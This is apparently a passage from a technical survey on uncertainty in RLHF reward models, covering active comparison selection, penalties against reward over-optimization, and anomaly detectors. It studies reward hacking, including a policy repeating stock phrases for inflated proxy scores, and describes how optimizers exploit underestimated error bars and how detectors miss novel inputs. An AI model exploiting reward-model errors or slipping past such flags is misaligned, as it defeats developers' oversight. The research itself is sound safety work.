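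Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 60 synthetically labeled comparisons of short stretches of movement. PreferenceEKF predicted preferences as well as or better than a deep ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and random sampling of the last layer's weights. It trained about five times as fast as the ensemble.

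The score used to choose comparisons mattered for every method. Expected information gain, which is high when sampled reward models confidently disagree, was the only score with which all five methods did at least as well as random choice. Simple disagreement and the entropy of the average prediction were less reliable. Better reward models didn't lead to better behaviour, since agents performed about equally well whichever active method their rewards came from. None of the methods predicted preferences well on labels from many different people. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of current language models.

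### Evidence that random choice is hard to beat

Doubts about active selection date back to the 2017 work that popularized training neural networks on human comparisons. In that work, humans labeled comparisons on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed. According to Cercola and colleagues, the experiments showed that this selection made results worse on some tasks.

Gleave and Irving (2022) tested the idea on language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained model, each with different starting values for its last layer. Choosing comparisons by the ensemble's uncertainty did no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its estimates of epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected the ensemble members were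 too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Linearized methods might avoid this problem because they don't depend on differences between separately trained networks. However, a last-layer method still can't account for anything the shared features leave out.

The broadest recent test, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), compared random and active selection for DPO with fresh responses, using models with up to 7 billion weights. For the harmlessness experiments, the table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the initial model's, first for random and then for active selection. Each figure is an average over three runs.

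| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |
| Skywork | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |

Active selection won six of the twelve comparisons and lost the other six. It did worst with GPT-5-mini, the only general-purpose language model among these judges. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection.

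The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. With the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, some Gemma-2B runs with random selection collapsed, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 and 12.4 percentage points, respectively. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce variation in fragile settings but is hard to recommend as a default.

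The study's active method first picks the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The study did not test a linearized rule. High entropy often means only that a prompt has many good answers. A large reward difference means that the model already predicts the preference confidently, so p(1 − p) is small. The method also has no counterpart to H, so it can pick many similar pairs. ActiveDPO outperformed a similar heuristic, which did worse than random selection on Llama-2.

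Two of the findings still matter for linearized methods. One is that a gradient-based rule takes more compute, because it needs backward passes as well as forward passes for every candidate. At an assumed $4 per hour for a GPU, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, which is little compared with the cost of a batch of human labels but significant if another model labels the pairs almost for free.

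The other concerns evaluation. In the ActiveDPO experiments on WebGPT, the DeBERTa reward model supplied both the labels and the scores. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against the same reward model with random selection, the win rate reached 97.9% while benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. In an extreme case with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty responses but still had a win rate above 70%. Higher scores from such a judge are therefore weak evidence of better responses, though ActiveDPO's training runs were different and may not have had this problem.

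### Ensembles and large quality gaps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested several selection rules on a larger scale. They collected responses from 30 language models and estimated rewards and uncertainties with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. A large language model acted as the judge. They used the chosen pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

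| Pair chosen for each prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest bounds on the preference probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest gap that the bounds allow | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| A large and a small model of the same family | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone worked worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning. For the reward model it worked slightly better, but by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The rules designed to find pairs with a large gap in quality worked far better for fine-tuning, where 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way gave better models than 60,000 random ones.

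Most of that gain probably came from the gap rather than the uncertainty estimates. Pairing a large model with a small one uses no error bars or judge, and it gave the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model. The rule that combined the estimated gap with the uncertainty did well on both, and it requires the judge to assess only two responses per prompt instead of 30.

These results count against choosing the widest interval, but they don't directly test the rule based on H. The ensemble's bounds treat each reward separately, so uncertainty that two responses share, such as the effect of an unfamiliar language, doesn't cancel. A linearized rule that uses the difference between the responses' Jacobians wouldn't select a pair because of this shared uncertainty.

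### What the ranking has to get right

Choosing comparisons by ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ alone only requires ranking them correctly by uncertainty, so a reward model that fails a calibration test can still be used to find good comparisons. Rules that weigh the error bar against the predicted margin, including the rule of picking the comparison with the largest possible gap, also require error bars of the right width.

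The prior precision can change which pair even the simple rule picks, because it affects uncertainty more in unfamiliar directions than in familiar ones. For example, one pair might differ by three units in feature 2, and another by one unit in feature 3. With a prior precision of 1, their standard deviations are 1.5 and 1, so the rule picks the first pair. With a prior precision of 0.1, the standard deviations are 1.7 and 3.2, so it picks the second.

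The ranking also has to reflect what labels can teach. To check this, a developer can set aside part of the budget for randomly chosen pairs and look at three things:

- **Errors.** Among the random pairs, the model should be wrong more often where the error bar is wide than where it is narrow, even after allowing for the size of the predicted margin. If it isn't, the error bars add nothing to the model's ordinary confidence.
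- **Changes after retraining.** Predictions should move more on the selected pairs than on random ones. If they don't, the selected labels are mostly telling the model what it already knew.
- **Agreement between people.** Two people should label a sample of both kinds of pair. If they disagree much more often on the selected pairs, the rule may be finding near-ties or nonsense, where more labels would help little.

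The random pairs are also the only safe test set, because the selected pairs are unusual by design. A prior precision or temperature fitted to the selected pairs may be wrong for ordinary comparisons.

The decisive test is to train one model on selected pairs and another on the same number of random pairs, then compare them on held-out random pairs. Differences can be small, so the developer should repeat the training with several seeds and use thousands of test comparisons. If the labels are then used to train a language model, the developer should also have its responses evaluated by a judge that played no part in the labelling, and run a benchmark of general ability to catch the kind of collapse that Oh and colleagues found.

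## Discounting rewards the reward model is unsure of

A reward model will score some responses too high no matter how carefully a developer chooses comparisons, and a language model trained to earn high scores will tend to learn to produce those responses. This causes over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stagnates or falls. Developers might prevent this by using error bars to identify uncertain scores and lower them.

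### How a search for high scores finds errors

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose n is 1,000 and the true quality of the responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the half of the responses that resemble its training data, and 2 on the unfamiliar half.

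The best-scoring familiar response typically has a reward of about 3.1 and a true quality of 3.0, while the best-scoring unfamiliar response has a reward of about 6.8 and a true quality of 1.4. The system picks the unfamiliar response because large errors produce the highest scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, learned from these labels. The gold model then scored the responses that the proxies favoured.

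For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed the formula

R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and original language models, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level when d is twice as large. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in it.

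If all the errors came from one Gaussian distribution, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that the falls in gold reward they observed need another explanation. One possibility is that the errors are larger for some kinds of response than for others, a difference that error bars should show.

More data delays the problem, but the gains are slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Each tenfold increase in data therefore raises the peak slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

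Their theory also sets an upper limit on the reward achievable with a given number of comparisons. This limit holds however the comparisons are used, so under the theory's assumptions an uncertainty penalty can't raise the reward above it. A penalty can at most bring the reward closer to the limit and keep it from falling after its peak.

### Subtracting a multiple of the error bar

The usual remedy is to rank responses by the lower confidence bound r − βu. The table applies it to four responses to one prompt.

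| Response | Reward r | Uncertainty u | r − u | r − 10u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct sentence | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Clear explanation | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Detailed explanation | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Repeated stock phrases | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | −8.9 |

Without a penalty, the system picks the repeated phrases. With β = 1, it picks the detailed explanation. With β = 10, it picks the single sentence, because the penalty outweighs almost everything the reward model has learned about quality.

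The right β also depends on how many candidates the system searches. In the earlier example with two kinds of response, β = 1 is typically enough to favour the familiar kind when there are ten candidates. With 1,000 candidates and β = 1, the best unfamiliar response has a bound of about 4.8, compared with 2.9 for the best familiar one, and β has to exceed 2 to favour the familiar kind. A β tuned on a small search can therefore fail in a larger one.

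If a reward model accounted for its uncertainty perfectly, maximizing the expected reward would not require a penalty. Its scores would already reflect its large errors on unfamiliar responses, so the score of 6.8 would have been 1.4. Aouad and colleagues use this fact in a proof: if the proxy reward is the exact average of the gold reward given the data, then the expected proxy and gold rewards are equal under any policy that uses only those data. Over-optimization shows that real reward models do not meet this condition. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. The penalty is meant to protect against that misspecification, but it relies on a linearized error bar that comes from the same model.

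*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that theory can justify either rewarding or penalising uncertainty. Both derivations start from the standard training objective, the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the original language model. A Bayesian derivation averages over the possible rewards and adds u²/(2τ) to the reward, which favours uncertain responses. The other assumes an adversary who can shift the reward's distribution but is penalised for doing so. It subtracts the same amount, so a developer who uses this version is choosing to guard against the worst case.

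Their formula also removes the free multiplier. If τ is 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers a response's reward by 2.5 points. Doubling the standard deviation would quadruple the penalty to 10 points, so the formula needs accurate standard deviations. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, suggest that the tuned multipliers in earlier work may have been compensating for poor calibration.

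### The error bar on a single reward

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, which is a problem for any penalty based on the uncertainty of a single reward. Suppose a reward head has a feature that equals 1 for every response. The feature cancels in every comparison, so the data add nothing to its entry in H, and the variance of its weight stays at one over the prior precision. If the prior precision is 0.01, this adds 100 to the variance of every reward, even after a million comparisons.

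This extra variance can make the penalty ineffective. In the table, it would raise the uncertainty of the detailed explanation from 0.3 to 10.00 and that of the repeated phrases from 1.2 to 10.07. With β = 1, the two penalties would be nearly equal, so the system would pick the repeated phrases again. Penalizing the variance instead, with the score r − ku², avoids the problem in this case because the extra variance of 100 lowers every score by the same amount.

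The same thing happens with anything that all responses to a prompt share, such as its topic or language. The shared part can also be correlated with the parts that differ, and then even a variance penalty may rank the responses wrongly. A safer approach is to choose a reference response to the same prompt and compute the uncertainty of the difference:

u² = (z − z_ref)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z_ref)

Anything the two responses share then cancels. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) includes a reference vector in its pessimistic algorithm, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes one in a penalty. The 2025 penalty measures uncertainty from the features of the original language model's responses, so it reflects how unusual a response is more than what the reward model learned from the comparisons.

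### Laplace-LoRA with best-of-n sampling

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of linearized error bars for this purpose in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They applied Laplace-LoRA to a proxy reward model with 70 million weights. A language model with 1.4 billion weights generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion weights supplied the training labels and the final scores.

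They give an example of over-optimization from a separate reinforcement learning run without a penalty. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, the language model kept repeating phrases such as "ensure quality". The proxy gave the response a reward of 7.1, but the gold model gave it −0.9.

In the best-of-n experiments, the gold reward of responses chosen by the ordinary proxy began to fall at large n. Penalizing either the standard deviation or the variance gave considerably higher gold rewards, with the variance penalty perhaps slightly better. The penalty grew as n increased, which suggests that the highest-scoring responses tended to have wider error bars. Yang and colleagues plot these results for a range of multipliers but don't tabulate them.

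An ensemble of proxies performed much better than a single proxy, and adding Laplace error bars to the ensemble helped further. However, the formula used for the ensemble's variance assumes that the members' errors are independent and ignores disagreement between the members. For the earlier pair of networks that predicted rewards of 1 and 3, the formula gives a combined standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 1.12.

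Best-of-n sampling is also a mild test, because it selects among responses from the original language model, and the proxy was trained on pairs of responses from that same model. Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the original model would almost never write. Yang and colleagues say in their conclusion that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but they present no results for it.

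*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites this work as evidence that uncertainty can reduce over-optimization. It uses a different approach, in which a reward model infers its reward distribution from a few examples in the prompt.

### AdvPO and reinforcement learning

Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested last-layer error bars during reinforcement learning (*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, 2024). They used PPO, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-reward responses more likely. The language model and the reward model each had 7 billion weights.

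Zhang and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where e is the response's final-layer feature vector and b is a multiplier. The matrix M is a multiple of the identity plus the sum of eeᵀ over every response in the training comparisons. For an infinitely wide network, a theorem bounds the reward error by this quantity plus a constant. The constant covers error from the earlier layers, and they drop it because it is the same for every response. In a real network, that error probably varies between responses.

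M sums the features of single responses, whereas H sums the feature differences within each comparison. Suppose both responses in each of 100 comparisons have a value of 1 for some feature. With a prior precision of 1, M has an entry of 201 for that feature and gives its weight a standard deviation of 0.07. But the paired responses don't differ in this feature, so the comparisons contain no information about its weight, and H gives it a standard deviation of 1. If the language model later learns to change this feature, M will understate the uncertainty of the resulting reward.

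Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the uncertainty estimates could be used to detect over-optimization. They labelled the comparisons with a 13-billion-weight gold model and deliberately mislabelled 30% of the pairs. They then ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, to encourage reward hacking. The estimated uncertainty generally rose as the proxy and gold rewards diverged. An ensemble of three 3-billion-weight reward models tracked the divergence less well, especially on Reddit summaries, and using five models did not fix this.

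### Penalizing the average response

The simplest way to use these error bars is to subtract a penalty from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, instead finds the one set of last-layer weights for the reward model, within the confidence region, that is worst for the language model's responses on average, and trains the language model against those weights.

AdvPO is less pessimistic than the per-response method. Suppose an uncertain feature has a value of +1 for half of the responses and −1 for the other half. A wrong weight on that feature would make half of the rewards too high and half too low, so the average would still be right. AdvPO applies no penalty in this case, while the per-response method penalizes every response.

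Averaging can hide rare failures, which is a problem for safety. Suppose every response deviates by 0.5 in one uncertain direction, and 1% of them also deviate by 3 in another, with a variance of 1 for each weight. The average deviation is 0.5 in the first direction and 0.03 in the second, so the rare responses raise AdvPO's penalty only from 0.500b to 0.501b. If the penalty were computed for each response and then averaged, it would rise from 0.500b to 0.525b, which is about 28 times the increase.

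AdvPO also compares the language model's responses with reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won and lost when the reward models learned from real human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie.

| Comparison | Dialogues: won / lost | Reddit summaries: won / lost |
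|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The first row tests the error bars most directly. On the 200 dialogue prompts, the per-response penalty won 67 comparisons and lost 54, a difference that chance could easily produce. Its lead on the 100 summary prompts is harder to attribute to chance.

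AdvPO's lead over PPO on summaries comes partly from the reference responses. When PPO also used them, the lead shrank from 57 points to 16. Both margins in that row are a little under two standard errors, though both favor AdvPO.

The researchers also chose checkpoints differently for the two methods. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, although an over-optimized model can also achieve the highest reward. For AdvPO, they looked for a checkpoint with a high reward and no continuous rise in uncertainty. Choosing the PPO checkpoint by the same rule would show how much of AdvPO's gain comes from the penalty during training.

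### Four methods on the same benchmark

Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each built a training method around one kind of error bar. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares several kinds of error bar directly:

- **MLP ensemble.** Twenty small networks read the features of a frozen language model, and the spread of their rewards is the uncertainty.
- **LoRA ensemble.** Eight separately trained adapters, each with its own linear head, take the place of the small networks.
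- **Dropout with DPO.** A language model trained by direct preference optimization supplies an implicit reward, and 20 random dropout masks supply the spread.
- **Bayesian linear head.** One linear head on a frozen language model has a Laplace approximation over its weights, using the unweighted Hessian. This is the only linearized method of the four.

The researchers started from two families of models. Qwen3 consists of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights that its developers had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout methods needed more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models with up to 4 billion weights.

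They trained on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). They tested on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

To rank the methods, they call a prediction confident if the intervals r ± βu for the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

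score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the MLP ensemble beat it when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better starting from Skywork-Reward-V2 than from plain Qwen3, because they can't improve its features. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

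The score depends on both accuracy and the quality of the error bars. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident on 400 of those and 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its error bars are informative, because it is right on 91% of its confident predictions and 71% of the others. If all its error bars shrank to zero, every prediction would count as confident and its score would rise from 0.37 to 0.40. A better starting model can therefore raise the score without improving the error bars.

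### What a small bound error shows

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights trained on UltraFeedback, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01 on RewardBench. Across all settings, ECE was typically at most 0.10 and bound error at most 0.04, but the MLP ensemble's bound error rose sharply on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model.

To compute the bound error, the researchers convert the reward intervals into upper and lower bounds on the preference probability and sort the predictions into bins by one of these bounds. For upper bounds, a bin counts as an error only if people preferred the response more often than the bin's average upper bound. The bound error is the average excess, weighted by bin size. Lower bounds give the same result because each pair appears in both orders.

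Bounds of 0% and 100% are never wrong, so a method can score perfectly on this measure by giving very wide bounds. Averaging within a bin can also hide violations. Suppose every upper bound in a bin is 80%, and the true probability is 95% for half of the pairs and 60% for the other half. The average true probability is 77.5%, which is below 80%, so the bin has no error even though half of its bounds are too low.

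Even a model without error bars can have a low bound error. If both bounds equal the predicted probability, the bound error is half the ECE, so an ECE of 0.02 gives a bound error of 0.01. The measure doesn't distinguish useful error bars from infinitely wide ones, or from none if the predictions are well calibrated.

The researchers also selected for this result. When they tuned each method on UltraFeedback, they discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, then chose the remaining setting with the best ranking score. The test on different data is still informative, but the methods tested had already passed a calibration filter.

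Combining two separate reward intervals also makes the test easier. Combining them this way ignores the correlation between the rewards, so the bounds are at least as wide as bounds on the margin with the same β. They can be many times wider when the two responses share an unfamiliar feature.

The results also don't support any particular interval width. The multiplier was 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the MLP ensemble and dropout. If the Bayesian head's Gaussian were correct, an interval of half a standard deviation on each side of the mean would contain the true reward only 38% of the time.

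The paper's formulas also appear to use two different prior precisions, because the same λ is used in a training loss averaged over comparisons and a Hessian summed over them. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the training penalty corresponds to a prior precision of 620, while the Hessian uses 0.01. If the code follows the formulas, the error bars in directions without data are about 250 times wider than they would be with a precision of 620.

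The study left out reinforcement learning to assess the error bars separately from the complications of training a language model. Its results therefore describe existing test responses, none of which came from a search for high reward and low estimated uncertainty.

### When the search also exploits the error bars

An optimizer that maximizes r − βu favors responses whose reward is overestimated or whose uncertainty is underestimated. In the earlier example of 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar responses, if the error bars are correct except that 50 of the unfamiliar responses get an uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 2, the uncertainty still separates unfamiliar from familiar responses with an AUROC of 0.95.

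With β = 3, the best familiar response has a lower bound of about 2.5. The best of the 50 misjudged responses has a reward of about 5.0 and a lower bound of 4.4, so the system picks it. Its true quality is about 1.0, which is worse than the 1.4 the system would have got with no penalty. An error bar that is right for 95% of responses can therefore be wrong for the one the search selects.

A linear head misses whatever its features leave out, and even with good features it can keep rewarding longer responses after people stop liking them. Suppose the weight on length is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 2, one extra unit of length raises the lower bound by 0.4, and ten units raise it by 4. The reward and its standard deviation grow at the same rate, so the penalty never stops the language model from writing longer responses, even if people stop liking them after three units. A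 variance penalty with k = 1 stops it only at 30 units.

To test for this kind of failure, a developer can save responses from several stages of penalized training and have a gold model or people score them. Among responses with the same estimated uncertainty, the reward model's typical error should stay the same throughout training. If responses with u = 0.3 have errors of about 0.3 at the start and 1.0 at the end, the language model has learned to produce responses whose uncertainty is underestimated.

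The closest evidence comes from AdvPO's runs with a gold model, where the gold reward fell under PPO but stayed high under AdvPO, and the estimated uncertainty stayed stable. The stable uncertainty is weak evidence by itself, because a language model that exploited the error bars would also keep it low. The gold reward is better evidence that the error bars still worked after 1,500 steps. However, AdvPO also kept the language model closer to its starting point, so some of the benefit may have come from optimizing less.

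Results for ensembles are less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. A linearized method built on one trained network has even less variety, since every plausible set of weights uses the same Jacobians.

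Other uncertainty penalties have also had some success. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to give unreliable rewards less influence during reinforcement learning, and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer hacking incidents, but in simple grid worlds, where there are far fewer ways to exploit a reward than in written language.

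A developer who doubts the error bars can also limit how far the policy moves from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the KL divergence that the data can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidates. A KL limit doesn't depend on the reward model's uncertainty estimates, but it restricts good and bad changes alike. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. To be worth adding, an uncertainty penalty should therefore achieve a higher gold reward than ordinary training at the same KL divergence.

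## Flagging anomalous inputs

During training, developers can use error bars to lower doubtful rewards. Once a system is in use, the same error bars can pick out unusual inputs for a person, or a more careful automatic check, to examine. With a linearized network, a developer can set up such a flag as follows:

1. Compute the total curvature H from the training data, as for any other error bar.
2. Collect normal inputs that played no part in training, and compute the variance J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ for each.
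3. Decide what share of normal inputs reviewers can afford to see, and set the threshold so that this share of the variances lies above it.
4. Compute the variance of each new input, and send the input for review if it exceeds the threshold.

The inputs in step 2 have to be new because each training example reduces its own variance. A threshold based on training examples would therefore be too low and cause too many false alarms.

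With 10,000 normal inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold lies just below the ten largest variances. Because only ten inputs exceed it, the true rate could easily be 0.07% or 0.13%. The overall scale of the error bars doesn't affect which inputs are flagged, because multiplying every variance by the same number multiplies the threshold by that number too.

### The last-layer variance as a distance

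In a last-layer method, the Jacobian is the feature vector z, so the score is zᵀH⁻¹z. This is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, a standard anomaly score that measures how far a point lies from the average of the data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Its square is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is their covariance. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10, another has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. An input 10 units above average in the first feature has a d² of 1. An input only 1 unit above average in the second has a d² of 100, so it is far more unusual.

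For linear regression with an intercept, unit noise, N training examples and a negligible prior precision, the variance is (1 + d²)/N, where d is the Mahalanobis distance. Ranking inputs by variance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance.

Without an intercept, the variance measures distance from zero instead of from the mean. If a feature was always between 9 and 11 in training, an input with a value of 0 is extremely unusual, but that feature adds nothing to its variance because the uncertain weight is multiplied by 0. Reward models have this problem because any intercept cancels when they learn from comparisons. Measuring each response's difference from a typical reference response, as is done for reward penalties, largely avoids this problem.

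Many detectors use the Mahalanobis distance directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual version for classifiers, in which each class has its own mean and the score is the distance to the nearest mean. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies this to a safety filter for language models, with one mean for safe requests and one for unsafe requests, and flags requests that are far from both.

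### Confidence far from the data

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) gave a theoretical reason to put a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. Earlier research had shown that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up, even though the scaled input may look nothing like the training data.

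A last-layer Gaussian limits this effect because, far from the data, the logit m and its standard deviation s both grow in proportion to the multiplier. Their growth cancels in the averaging formula σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)), so the confidence levels off. For example, if m and s are both 2 at the original input, the confidence rises from 78% to at most 83%. Without the Gaussian, it would rise from 88% towards 100%.

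Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limiting confidence is at most

σ(‖θ‖ / √(πv/8))

where θ is the mean of the last-layer weights and v is the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction. The theorem covers classifiers with two classes and fixed ReLU features. It also relies on the approximate averaging formula. The bound applies in the limit as the multiplier goes to infinity. If the feature network has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's weighted sum), the bound also holds for every sufficiently large multiplier.

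The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the reward-head example with fitted weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the smallest variance is 0.01, and the bound is above 99.99%. More training data reduces the variance and loosens the bound further.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to distinguish two similar CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on random noise multiplied by 100. The last-layer Gaussian lowered the average confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 50.6% and raised the AUROC for detecting it from 0.11 to 0.995. But they had chosen the prior variance partly by its effect on random noise, which made the test easier.

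The last-layer method failed with ten classes of handwritten digits, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 stayed at 99.9%, and the AUROC was 0.10. A Gaussian over all the layers lowered the confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.97. The last-layer method helped little with more realistic anomalies. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of house numbers, it raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964.

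Later methods remove the remaining overconfidence. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds an infinite set of ReLU features, so that the variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data instead of the square, and confidence falls to its minimum far from the data. PreLoad, a method in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026), adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. The logit for this class grows faster than the others as inputs move away from the data.

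These results matter less for language models. A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can multiply it by 2,000, and normalization layers keep the signals inside the network at a standard size. An anomalous prompt is more likely to be an unusual combination of familiar parts.

### New inputs with familiar features

A last-layer score fails if the network maps a new kind of input onto familiar features, a problem known as feature collapse. In the reward-head example, this gave the strange pair of responses the same standard deviation of 0.1 as the familiar comparisons, so no threshold can flag the strange pair without also flagging the familiar ones.

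Feature collapse happens because a network learns features that help with its training task, and these may not distinguish the training data from other inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The training task didn't require telling cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped, and the AUROC was only 0.537.

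Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. To estimate the best possible performance, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the features of normal and anomalous images, using labeled examples of both, although real detectors don't have the anomalous examples in advance. Even with a very large image model pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC on a difficult set of new objects was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. The researchers call this gap irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might narrow it.

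Actual detectors did worse, largely because the Mahalanobis distance includes many directions irrelevant to the anomaly. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one kind of anomaly worked poorly for others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what to look for.

Tests with obvious anomalies can hide these weaknesses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) used epistemic uncertainty from a Laplace approximation to distinguish anomalous images from ImageNet photographs. The AUROC was 0.994 for images of house numbers but 0.811 for photographs of places, which look more like ImageNet photographs.

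Averaging over a text's tokens can also make different inputs look alike. Suppose a feature has the values 1 and −1 on the two tokens of one text and 0 on both tokens of another. Its average is 0 for both texts. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that the Mahalanobis distance cannot separate normal and anomalous texts in such cases. AdaptiveGuard averages in this way. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which looks for unfamiliar situations in robot control, computes a separate distance for each token position and reports that this works better.

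Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty for this purpose at all, because with unlimited training data, uncertainty about the weights would vanish but anomalous inputs would still exist. When they tested a last-layer Laplace approximation, detection worsened as the training set grew, until it was close to an ordinary network's.

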